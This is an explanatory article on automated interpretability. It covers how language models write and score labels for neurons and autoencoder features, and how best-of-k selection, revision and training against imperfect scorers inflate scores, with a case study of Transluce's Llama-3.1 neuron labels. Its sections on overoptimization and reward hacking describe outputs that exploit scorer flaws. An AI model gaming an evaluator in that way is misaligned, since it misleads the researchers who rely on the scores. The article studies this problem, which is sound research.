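# What happens when feature explanations are optimized against automated scorers

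## How a feature explanation is written and scored

Automated interpretability uses language models to describe, in ordinary language, what the internal parts of a neural network respond to. One model, the explainer, writes a short text for one part, such as "names of months". An automatic procedure, the scorer, then gives the text a number, usually by testing how well a reader given only the text can predict when that part becomes active. Researchers first used this score to report how good their explanations were. Some now also use it to produce explanations, by keeping the highest-scoring candidates, rewriting those that score badly, or training the explainer to score well. How much we can trust an explanation produced this way depends on what the score measures and what it leaves out.

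### The subject model and its features

The network under study, called the subject model, is itself a language model. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes many intermediate numbers for each token before predicting the next one. Some of these numbers are the activations of neurons, the basic units of the network. A neuron is easy to explain when it has a high activation on only a few tokens and a person can name what those tokens have in common.

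Many neurons respond to more than one kind of input. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes one that responds strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and use sparse autoencoders to separate their meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network with one hidden layer, trained to reproduce the subject model's activations. The hidden layer is much wider than the input, but only a few of its units are non-zero on any one token. In the autoencoders that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues studied in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025), fewer than 60 were. These hidden units are more likely than neurons to have a single describable meaning. A "feature" is a number that the subject model yields for each token, taken from either a neuron or a hidden unit of an autoencoder.

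Models have too many features for people to label by hand. GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, has about 300,000 neurons, and a single autoencoder on one layer of a newer model can have 131,000 features. Paulo and colleagues estimate that machine-written labels cost about $200 per million features.

### Explain, simulate, compare

Most later work builds on a procedure from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023). The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

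The procedure first runs the subject model over a large body of text and collects the excerpts on which a neuron is most active. The explainer receives a few of these excerpts as a list, with one token per line and the neuron's activation beside each token. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the procedure sets negative activations to zero, scales the rest to a range from 0 to 10 and converts them to integers. For neurons active on fewer than a fifth of tokens, the prompt lists only the tokens with non-zero values, to avoid long columns of zeros. The explainer then writes a short explanation from this list.

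A second model, the simulator, then receives the explanation and some excerpts without their activations. It predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. In some implementations, such as *SAGE* (2025), the simulator assigns a probability to each answer from "0" to "10", and the prediction is the average of those answers weighted by their probabilities.

The last step compares the predicted activations *p* with the real activations *a*. The simulation score is their Pearson correlation:

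r = Σ(a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(p − p̄)² ]

Here ā and p̄ are the averages, and the sums run over the pooled tokens of all excerpts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means the two have no linear relation.

Ablation scoring is a more direct test. It replaces the subject model's real activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, report that Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation because ablation took a lot of compute and the two scores agreed reasonably well.

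In July 2024, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, illustrated the problem of scoring with a feature that is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". Suppose we compare two candidate labels for this feature on the text "Don't stop at the bus stop", with each word as one token. The numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

| | Don't | stop | at | the | bus | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
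| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "the word *stop*" | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Predicted from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 2, so their deviations from the average are −2, 8, 0, −2, −2 and −2. The predictions from the first label average 3 and deviate by −3, 6, −3, −3, −3 and 6. Multiplying the two sets of deviations token by token and adding the products gives 54. The squared deviations sum to 80 for the real activations and 108 for the predictions, so the score is 54 / √(80 × 108), or about 0.58. The same steps for the second label give 48 / √(80 × 30), or about 0.98. Its prediction of 6 where the real value is 10 does not lower the score, because correlation ignores the overall scale of the predictions.

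If the text is changed to "Don't stop singing that old song" and the real activations stay the same, both labels lead the simulator to mark only the second token, and both score 0.98. The broad label is still just as wrong, but no token in the new text exposes the mistake.

The choice of texts matters as much as the formula. A neuron may be inactive on nearly all random excerpts, so scoring on random text alone requires a great many of them. Researchers usually combine the excerpts that activate the neuron most with random ones, a method called top-and-random scoring. OpenAI found more than 1,000 neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

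A simulator gets part of its top-and-random score by distinguishing top-activating excerpts from random ones. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, used 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, on which GPT-4's simulator reached a pooled correlation of 0.160. A rule that uses neither the explanation nor the text, and predicts activity on the first five excerpts in each file, reached 0.227 because the files list the top-activating excerpts first. Chen chose this rule after seeing the data, which biases its score upward. Even so, a simulator can raise its score considerably under this formula by predicting higher activity across a whole top-activating excerpt, without locating the active tokens.

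### Detection, fuzzing and generation scores

Simulation is slow and costly because it needs a prediction for every token. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features on 100 texts each with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model would cost about $3,600 with the cheaper form of simulation, compared with $588 for detection and $676 for fuzzing. The price matters when someone wants to score many candidate labels for each feature.

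In detection, the scorer judges whether a whole text activates the feature. It receives the label and a shuffled batch of five short texts and returns a 1 or a 0 for each. Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating texts per feature, ten from each tenth of the activation distribution, and 100 non-activating texts. A common summary is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating texts the scorer marks 1 and the share of non-activating texts it marks 0. Random guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

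Because the activating texts include weak activations, detection penalizes labels that describe only the strongest ones. One feature in the Paulo study responds to "buffer", "buff" and "Buffy". A label written from the top activating texts mentioned only buffers that separate or protect something, and its detection score was 0.74. A label written from texts across the whole activation range also covered the other words and scored 0.93. However, detection does not test whether a label identifies the right token, and it often passes labels that are too broad. For example, "the word *stop*" is too broad a label for a feature that activates on only some uses of the word. Most autoencoder features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so a random non-activating text is unlikely to contain "stop", and the label is not penalized. Catching this error requires close negatives, which are texts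 that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature, such as a sentence about a bus stop.

Fuzzing uses the same yes-or-no format but applies it to tokens. The scorer sees a text with some tokens between markers and judges whether those tokens fit the label. In correct examples, the markers surround tokens on which the feature is active. In the incorrect examples of EleutherAI's version, they surround a similar number of randomly chosen inactive tokens. Fuzzing exposes labels that name the right topic but the wrong words, though a label that names the right words in the wrong contexts can still score well. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to some uses of "is", which the explainer had labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information. The label scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, where no marker pointed the scorer to the verb.

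Fuzzing is also easier than simulation when a label is vague about where the feature activates. A label about web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the fuzzing scorer only had to separate marked links from marked non-links, while the simulator had to predict which parts of the address were active. Across 800 labels, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection scores.

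Fuzzing scores call for some caution. EleutherAI inspected its own scorer in 2024 and found that it did badly at recognizing wrongly marked examples. Chen found a different weakness in the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features and their labels. The activating texts in those runs are cropped windows, usually with the strongest token in the middle. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the label, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did read it. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code, and the rule's accuracy falls to 0.880 if the marks in the incorrect examples are at random positions. The language models showed little sign of using this cue, though only a few examples could have revealed whether they did.

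To compute a generation score, a language model writes new texts to fit the feature's label, and the subject model is run on them to test whether they activate the feature. *SAGE* measures the share of generated sentences whose highest activation exceeds half of the maximum seen in the feature's top examples. Atkinson and Feucht describe another version, which subtracts the average activation on unrelated text from the average on the generated texts and expresses the difference in standard deviations.

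Generation scores are good for catching labels that are too broad or wrong. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), texts written from a feature's Neuronpedia label, which was about web development instructions, did not activate the feature at all. Texts written from a label that named the programming language Dart and some of its core objects activated it strongly. Generation scores miss labels that are too narrow. If a label says "*stop* after *don't*", every generated sentence may activate the feature, and the score won't show that "won't stop" activates it too. A label that is too broad can also pass if the generating model happens to write only the typical cases.

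### What the score stands in for

A good explanation lets its reader predict the feature on new text, including text where the feature is inactive. A label has low recall if it misses cases where the feature is active, and low precision if it covers cases where the feature is inactive. For example, if a feature is active on only some uses of "stop", including those after "don't", the label "the word *stop*" has high recall but low precision, while "*stop* after *don't*" has high precision but low recall. EleutherAI argued that simulation scoring favors recall, since a simulator can mark every "stop" as active and still achieve a high correlation.

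Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured both errors in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, using 300 of the GPT-4 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit an explanation, placed each in a sentence and checked whether the neuron was active on it. For recall, they searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the explanation covered them. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. The test is strict because it counts any activation above zero, whereas a correlation depends mostly on large activations. Still, a reader relying on one of these high-scoring explanations would often have been wrong about whether the neuron was active.

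The paper also shows how a bad explanation can get a good score. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score is computed from ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts contains it is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the explanation would look perfect in nearly every draw.

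Scores generally depend in part on which activating examples are drawn. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) redrew the activating examples for the same features and computed how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. For simulation, the share was about zero on both subject models. On the smaller model, it was 0.18 for detection and 0.35 for fuzzing, values the paper also classes as poor.

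Human ratings partly support the scores. Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 labels matched about 700 texts. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. However, this task is easier than predicting the feature's activation on an unseen text, because the raters could see the text they were judging.

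Even an explanation that perfectly predicted a feature's activations would not show what the feature does inside the model. Huang and colleagues tested whether changing neurons' activations shifted the model's output as the explanations implied, and found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations suggested.

These gaps matter more once the score is used to decide which explanations people read. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The simplest way to make the score a target is selection, where the explainer writes several candidates for a feature and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. Revision goes further, because the explainer gets feedback on where its label failed and writes a new one. OpenAI reported in 2023 that this raised scores. In training, the score or a related signal changes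 the explainer's weights, so whatever earned a high score during training also affects the labels it later writes for features whose explanations nobody has scored.

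## Why picking the highest score overstates quality

Suppose an explainer writes 25 candidate labels for one feature and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score, which is best-of-k selection with k = 25. The winner is probably better than the average candidate, but it is also likely to be a label that the scorer overrates or that happened to be tested on easy texts, since either raises a label's score. Its score therefore tends to overstate its quality, and the overstatement grows with the number of candidates.

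### Quality, bias and luck

We can write a candidate's score as the sum of three parts:

S = Q + B + N

Q is the label's real quality, on the same scale as the score. B is the scorer's bias toward that label, the average error that remains however many contexts (text excerpts) the researcher draws in the usual way. N is the part of the score that would change with another draw of contexts.

The overly broad label "the word *stop*" can gain from both B and N. If one sample of texts happens to have no "stop" where the feature is inactive, the label gains through N, and another sample may show that the label is too broad. When the inactive texts are chosen at random, nearly every sample lacks such a case, so the undeserved gain belongs to B.

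Only differences among the candidates affect the choice. A scorer that adds 0.1 to every label overstates them all but still ranks them correctly. So let σ_Q, σ_B and σ_N be the standard deviations of the three parts among the candidates for one feature. Assume that the parts are independent and normally distributed, and that the candidates are independent of each other. The standard deviation of the score is then

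σ_S = √(σ_Q² + σ_B² + σ_N²)

Let m_k be the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.965 for 25 and 2.51 for 100. On average, the highest of k scores lies this far above the mean:

score gain = σ_S · m_k

Part of this lead is a lead in quality. When the parts are independent and normal, each one accounts for a share of the lead equal to its share of the variance. A candidate that scores x above the mean therefore has an expected quality (σ_Q²/σ_S²)·x above the mean. The researcher chooses on the score alone, so the rule also holds for the winner. Putting σ_S·m_k in place of x gives

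quality gain = (σ_Q² / σ_S) · m_k

The gains in bias and luck have the same form, with σ_B² or σ_N² on top.

For example, if σ_Q = 0.15, σ_B = 0.10 and σ_N = 0.05, then σ_S is about 0.187. The table shows how much the kept label exceeds the average candidate.

| Candidates | Score gain | Quality | Scorer bias | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.193 | 0.124 | 0.055 | 0.014 |
| 25 | 0.368 | 0.236 | 0.105 | 0.026 |
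| 100 | 0.469 | 0.302 | 0.134 | 0.034 |

If the researcher rescored the winning explanation out of 25 on fresh contexts, with the same scorer and the same way of drawing texts, its lead would drop from 0.368 to 0.341 on average. Rescoring removes the part of the lead that came from luck, but the new score still includes the 0.105 of scorer bias. A researcher could easily mistake such a small drop for proof that the original score was sound.

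Luck can also account for the largest part of the increase. Suppose the explainer writes 25 near-paraphrases, so that σ_Q is only 0.03 and σ_B is 0.02, while σ_N stays at 0.05. Selection then raises the score by 0.121, of which 0.080 is luck and 0.029 is quality. Scoring on four times as many independent contexts helps here because it halves σ_N, but it doesn't change σ_B.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) proves an equivalent formula using the correlation ρ between score and quality. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the gain is ρ·m_k. In the example, ρ is 0.15/0.187, or about 0.80, so selecting with this scorer achieves about 80% of the gain from a perfect scorer. To match a perfect scorer's gain from 25 candidates, the researcher would need about 85. The paper's shortcut, k^(1/ρ²), gives about 150, but Reddy M and Karmakar warn that it overstates the number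 needed at practical numbers of candidates.

### When more selection lowers quality

Under these assumptions, adding candidates never lowers the expected quality of the selected explanation, because σ_Q²/σ_S is positive and m_k rises with k. A large bias only makes expected quality increase more slowly.

If quality Q and bias B are jointly normal, expected quality does not rise and then fall as candidates are added, even when Q and B are correlated. With covariance c, the quality gain is ((σ_Q² + c)/σ_S)·m_k, where σ_S now includes the covariance. The gain is negative only when c is below −σ_Q². Labels with higher scores are then worse on average, so selection lowers expected quality from the second candidate on. Quality rises and then falls only if it increases with the score among ordinary candidates and decreases among the very highest scores.

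Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a small example of this that concerns a language model's answers but applies equally well to labels. Two candidates each come up 49% of the time. One has a quality of 0.9 and a score of 0.62, and the other has a quality of 0.6 and a score of 0.48. A third candidate comes up 2% of the time. Its quality is 0.4, but it has the highest score, 0.64, because the scorer gives 40% of its weight to a spurious property that this candidate has in full.

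With k draws, the rare candidate wins if it appears at least once, which has probability 1 − 0.98^k. The best candidate wins if it appears and the rare one does not, which has probability 0.98^k − 0.49^k. The middling candidate wins only if every draw produces it. Weighting the scores and qualities by these probabilities gives the following averages.

| Candidates drawn | Chance that the rare one wins | Average score | Average quality |
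|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 25 | 40% | 0.628 | 0.702 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |

Gans himself studies training, which shifts probability toward high-scoring answers, and shows that quality falls from 0.743 toward 0.4 as optimization pressure grows. The best-of-k values follow from the same numbers. Average quality peaks at four candidates, and with 19 or more, the highest-scoring candidate is worse on average than a random pick, even though its average score keeps rising. This pattern, in which further optimization raises the score while real quality stalls or falls, is called overoptimization.

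Scoring on fresh contexts would not help detect the problem here, because luck plays no part in the example. The correlation between score and quality would not help either. Over ordinary draws, the correlation is 0.88, higher than the 0.80 in the normal example, where quality never falls. The candidate that breaks the pattern makes up only one draw in fifty, so it barely affects the correlation.

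The normal example and Gans's example illustrate two of the four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in 2018. The normal example is regressional Goodhart. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated in this form, so choosing on the measure also selects for the difference between them. The paper calls it the easiest form to beat because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. A researcher who knew the three variances could multiply the winner's lead of 0.368 by σ_Q²/σ_S², or 0.64, and report the expected 0.236. When all candidates have the same variances, this correction changes the reported number but not the choice of winner.

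In extremal Goodhart, optimization leads to unusual cases where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds. Gans's rare candidate is a small example. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same process in language models, where strong optimization favors kinds of output that were scarce in the evaluator's training data. The human ratings that Paulo and colleagues collected, for example, provide little evidence about a label that scored highest because it was unlike the others.

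The harm also depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a measure as the goal plus an error. If the errors are normally distributed, the harm is weak. If they follow a power law and very large errors are more common than very large values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top values of the measure. Label scores have a limited range, so they cannot have power-law tails, but a small group of badly overrated labels can do similar damage.

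The other two forms are causal and adversarial. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes causal Goodhart as a case where the measure and the goal are related, but changing one may not change the other. For instance, good labels might tend to quote specific words only because easy features allow it. Adding quoted words to a difficult feature's label would then not improve the label. Adversarial Goodhart occurs when someone deliberately games the measure.

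### Evidence from reward models

The best-known measurements of overoptimization come from reward models, which are networks trained on comparisons between pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Human judgments are expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller proxy models on most of these labels, and optimized answers against the proxies.

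The researchers optimized against the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-k drew many answers from a fixed language model and kept the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changed the model's weights to make answers with high proxy scores more likely. In both cases, the gold score first rose and then fell as optimization continued.

To measure how far optimization had gone, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and the optimized distribution of answers. It is zero when the two are the same and grows as optimization favors answers that were originally rare. For best-of-k they calculated it as

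KL = log k − (k − 1)/k

with natural logarithms. This gives 0.64 for 4 candidates, 2.26 for 25 and about 10 for the 60,000 that the largest experiment used. With d = √KL, the gold score R, measured from its starting value, followed these curves:

best-of-k: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. On the best-of-k curve, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the decline was weaker. The team attributed the shortfall in α mainly to regressional Goodhart and expected that extremal Goodhart caused most of the decline.

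Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, citing a 2025 proof by Beirami and colleagues, that the formula for KL is only an upper bound. In Gans's example, selection can at most return the rare candidate every time, which is a divergence of log 50, or about 3.9, but the formula gives 5.9 for 1,000 draws. The divergence is limited in the same way for feature labels if the explainer keeps writing the same few texts.

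Gao and colleagues also found no clean rule for how the constants depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied this question in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached at any number of candidates. This peak grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, so each further gain required many times more data. For the smallest proxy, growth with log M fitted almost equally well. They also proved that, for normally distributed rewards, no method of choosing can raise average quality by more than σ_Q√(2·KL), where σ_Q is the standard deviation of quality. With σ_Q = 0.15 and 25 candidates, this ceiling is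 0.319. Choosing with a perfect scorer would raise average quality by 0.295, and the scorer in the normal example raised it by 0.236.

As the number of candidates grows, the real quality of the one an imperfect scorer picks can either decline or level off. Reddy M and Karmakar tested selection on short computer programs, which they could run to measure real quality. Their learned scorer rated each program using simple counts of its symbols. When programs consisted of only six kinds of symbols, the real quality of the selected program peaked at around 512 candidates and then declined. In a much larger space of about 10 billion programs, it levelled off.

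A judge's correlation with the truth also predicted the outcome poorly. Some language-model judges had a correlation of only about 0.12, yet with 32 candidates they achieved 74% of what a perfect judge would have, because they were good at recognizing the top candidates.

A reward model scores an answer using patterns it learned from earlier comparisons, whereas a feature scorer's predictions are checked against the feature's measured activations, so style alone cannot earn a label a high simulation score. Reward-model results therefore show how quality can decline, but not whether it would decline for labels or where the decline would begin. The small divergence that comes with 25 candidates does not guarantee safety, because in Gans's example quality starts to fall with the fifth candidate. Researchers have to measure the curve directly on explanations, as some have done for neuron descriptions.

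### How far selection, revision and training reach

Best-of-k returns only labels that the explainer wrote. If a label has probability p on each attempt, it appears among k candidates with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. An overrated label that comes up 2% of the time has a 40% chance of appearing among 25 candidates. If it comes up once in a million attempts, the chance is 0.0025%. Rarer scorer errors therefore become likely only slowly as k grows, and the researcher can inspect every losing candidate.

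Because feedback steers each new label, revision can take fewer attempts to reach a label that the explainer would almost never have written at the start. If the rounds of revision reuse the same contexts, gains due to luck can also accumulate. Wahi distinguishes revising a single output from revising instructions that a system reuses. An error in one revised label misleads readers about one feature, while a bad change to the explainer's instructions can affect every later label.

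The effects of such changes to instructions are hard to predict from the text, even though the text is easy to read. Wahi describes a system in which a revised prompt raised the share of written reasoning that a judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new outputs used the judge's favored vocabulary, but their precision at finding defects had not changed.

Training can turn an extremely unlikely label into a common one, and it does so for many features at once. Strictly speaking, the label was already possible, because a language model normally assigns some probability to every text. This change is in the explainer's weights, which are much harder to inspect than a list of candidates or an edited instruction.

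Selection's closeness to the original explainer is a weak reason to consider it the safest of the three methods. Wahi proves that if the scorer's error always lies within a range of width W, optimization can change the average error by at most W·√(KL/2). For best-of-k, this limit already exceeds W at 20 candidates, so it adds nothing to the fact that the average error can never change by more than W. For revision, capping the number of edited words does not limit KL, because one short instruction can change the outputs completely.

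The distance also doesn't show whether optimization is moving toward the scorer's errors or away from them. Wahi illustrates this with a calculation on five possible outputs, whose average quality is 0.309 before optimization. The calculation, which involved running no language models, compares best-of-k with two simple mathematical substitutes: a flexible one for training and a restricted one for changing a prompt.

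When the scorer overrates two rare, poor outputs, quality under best-of-k rises to 0.680 and then falls toward 0.100. Under the flexible method, quality peaks at 0.666 and ends at 0.398. The restricted method cannot concentrate on the worst output, and its quality ends at 0.603. When the scorer instead overrates the most common output, whose quality is zero, best-of-k and the flexible method lower quality from the start. The restricted method does not prevent the loss in this case, and its quality ends at 0.042.

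## Sampling many explanations and keeping the best

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest account of best-of-k selection on real neurons. In October 2024, the research lab Transluce released explanations for all 458,752 neurons in the MLP layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. The team sampled 25 candidate labels per neuron and kept the one with the highest simulation score. Activations can be negative as well as positive, so the team labelled both directions. One neuron, for example, takes its lowest values on mentions of the American West Coast and its highest on mentions of the east. The work cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, with three quarters spent on writing the candidates and one quarter on scoring them.

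### From raw text to a kept label

Choi and colleagues combined chat conversations with web pages and divided the texts into training, validation and test sets of equal size. They gave the explainer only training texts, used the validation texts to choose the winning candidate, and kept the test texts for a final check. They call the validation texts held out because the explainer was never given them. In a stricter sense these texts are not held out, because using them to choose the winner also inflates its score on them.

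For each neuron, the explainer, GPT-4o-mini, received 10 to 20 of the training texts that activated the neuron most, with double braces around the active tokens. The team varied the number of texts, the way it chose them and the worked example in the prompt so that the candidate explanations would differ. Rewording alone would probably have produced candidates with similar scores for each neuron. When van der Ben and colleagues paraphrased explanations and kept the scoring texts fixed, consistent differences between features accounted for 86% of the variation in simulation scores on one subject model and 93% on the other.

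Transluce shows five candidate explanations for neuron 8883 in layer 31. The texts that activate the neuron contain words such as "ABLE", "NOTABUG", the Italian "stabilito" and the Russian "наборов".

| Candidate label, some shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Terms from technical information or official documentation | 0.01 |
| Technical or context-specific words | 0.04 |
| Mentions of stability or reliability, or questions about quality | 0.08 |
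| Certain capital letters, especially "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments "ab", "stab", "LAB", "CAB", "aty", "НАБ", "EB" | 0.86 |

If Transluce had sampled only one explanation, it could easily have gotten one of the first three labels, which are almost useless to a reader. The selected label is much better, though a reader still has to guess what "aty" and "EB" have in common with the other fragments.

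The team computed each candidate's simulation score on the 20 validation texts with the highest activations and 5 random ones. An overly broad label could lose points only on the 5 random texts, which adds to the bias toward recall over precision that EleutherAI saw in simulation scoring.

Scoring 25 candidates for each direction of every neuron required a simulator that used little compute. Choi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token, given a label and a text. They did not yet have accurate labels to train it on, since the project was meant to produce them, so they trained a first simulator on 2,109 neurons, pairing each text with a randomly chosen candidate. They used this simulator to rank the candidates for a new sample of 2,000 neurons, then trained the final simulator on the top-ranked candidates.

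At first, the simulator could not score labels that mention the special markers between chat turns. It shares the subject model's tokenizer, which treats those markers as control symbols, so the team had to add substitute tokens to its vocabulary. Until then, a correct label for a neuron that responds to these markers could lose to a wrong one, no matter how many candidates the explainer wrote.

The team also used the best-scoring labels to train new explainers, a step called distillation. It sampled 50 candidates for each direction of 2,000 neurons, kept the best, and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write that label directly from the activating texts. This distilled explainer then wrote 25 candidates per direction, and the released labels come from these. The team also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on released labels for 8,000 neurons. Its labels scored slightly higher than those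 of the distilled GPT-4o-mini.

### What the rising curve measures

Using the original GPT-4o-mini, Choi and colleagues plotted the average score of the best label against the number of candidates for 2,000 random neurons. The score rose quickly over the first few candidates and then more and more slowly. A power law with an upper limit, or asymptote, fitted the points almost perfectly. Such a curve has the form

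average best score = L − c·k^(−b)

where L is the asymptote and c and b are positive constants. The team fitted the curve to the results for up to 25 candidates, and it correctly predicted those for 26 to 50.

Distillation raised scores at every number of candidates. Transluce estimated that the original explainer would need 150 candidates to match the distilled explainer's score with 50. Each distilled explainer also had a higher fitted asymptote than the model whose labels it had learned from, though the second round of distillation helped much less. The explainers had not been trained on any of the 2,000 neurons in this comparison, so the improvement carried over to new neurons.

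These curves would rise even if the score had nothing to do with label quality, because adding a candidate can only raise the highest score or leave it unchanged. Suppose a scorer gave every label a random number between 0 and 1. The average best score among k candidates would then be k/(k + 1), which is 0.50 for one candidate, 0.83 for 5, 0.96 for 25 and 0.98 for 50. This curve also follows a power law toward an asymptote (its distance from 1 is 1/(k + 1)), and a fit to the first 25 points would predict the next 25. A good fit can therefore help predict the best score for a given number of candidates, but it doesn't show that the labels are improving.

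The fitted asymptotes for the original and distilled explainers differ because they are extrapolated from at most 25 candidates. With unlimited sampling, both explainers would eventually find the same best label, since training only changes how likely each label is. The difference shows that distillation made high-scoring labels more common, as intended. Whether people would also find those labels more accurate depends on which kinds of labels the simulator scores highly.

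### Scores on new texts

For each of 100 random neurons, Choi and colleagues chose the label that scored best out of 25 on the validation texts, then scored that label again on the test texts. The two scores differed by 0.04 on average, with the test score often slightly lower, and were highly correlated across neurons. They concluded that overfitting to the validation texts was not a major problem, although it might bias the reported scores slightly upward.

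The small gap is good evidence that luck in the choice of texts explains little of the winners' scores at k = 25. The gap can't measure the simulator's own bias, because that bias also affects the scores on fresh texts.

The high correlation also doesn't show that the team kept the best explanation. Some neurons are much easier to explain than others, and in several layers the scores form two separate clusters. An easy neuron will tend to score well on both sets of texts no matter which of several decent explanations the team keeps. To test the choice, the team would have had to score the rejected explanations on the test texts too and count how often the same explanation scored highest on both sets.

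The result also seems to conflict with the near-zero reliability that van der Ben and colleagues found for simulation scores when they redrew the activating examples. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Van der Ben and colleagues used features from sparse autoencoders and 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens per corpus, whereas Transluce scored each neuron on the 20 texts that activated it most strongly, taken from a much larger collection. Sets of extreme examples may resemble each other more when they are drawn from a larger collection. If so, Transluce's scores are stable partly because they cover a narrow part of each neuron's behavior, and Transluce warns that its labels may not fit weaker activations.

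Apart from the comparison with human labels, all of Transluce's reported scores come from validation texts. The team gave computing time as the reason, estimating that scoring the winning explanations for all neurons on test texts would take 116 GPU hours. That would have added about 4% to the 2,891 GPU hours already used to choose the winners, since only one of the 25 candidates for each neuron needs a second score.

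### Machine labels against human labels

Choi and colleagues also compared their labels with human ones. Four experts wrote labels for a few neurons, and the one who consistently scored higher, an author of the study, then labeled 100 random neurons. This annotator saw the same kind of training texts as the explainer and could revise each label after seeing its score on the validation texts. The annotator tried about three labels per neuron, and the explainer tried 25. For both, the team kept the label with the highest validation score and then scored it on the test texts.

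Because the simulator was trained on machine-written labels, it might have been biased toward them. The team therefore repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted to act as a simulator without fine-tuning.

| Simulator | Machine labels | Human labels | Neurons where the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, 8 billion parameters | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted, 70 billion parameters | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

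The machine's advantage was statistically significant with both simulators, but the evidence was much weaker with the prompted simulator (p = 0.02) than with the other (p = 4 × 10⁻⁹).

The drop from 75 wins to 65 is weak evidence that some of the machine labels' advantage existed only for the fine-tuned simulator. Average machine and human scores both fell by about 38%, so the machine labels' relative lead stayed at roughly 11 or 12%. If the machine labels had relied more on quirks of the fine-tuned simulator, their scores should have fallen further than the human ones. A noisier simulator could also turn some wins into losses without any change in the real difference.

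But the human annotator had also revised labels against the fine-tuned simulator, so any quirk of that simulator might have raised both sets of scores. The two simulators also share a model family, a scoring formula and a reliance on strongly activating texts, so an overly broad label could score well with both. The comparison is some evidence against errors specific to one simulator, but much weaker evidence against errors common to this way of scoring.

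The number of attempts also affects the best score. Under the normal model of best-of-k selection, the best of 3 candidates lies about 0.85 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 25 about 1.97. If the person and the machine wrote equally good labels on average, a standard deviation of only 0.054 among candidates would be enough to produce the machine's entire lead of 0.06. The five candidates for neuron 8883 varied far more than that. This calculation is rough because the annotator's attempts were revisions rather than independent draws, but the person may well have written better labels on average.

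This may not matter to someone who needs half a million labels. The annotator spent about 3.6 minutes per neuron, and at that pace, labelling one direction of every neuron would take about 27,500 hours. The machine can easily make extra attempts, which is an advantage if they produce labels that are better for readers.

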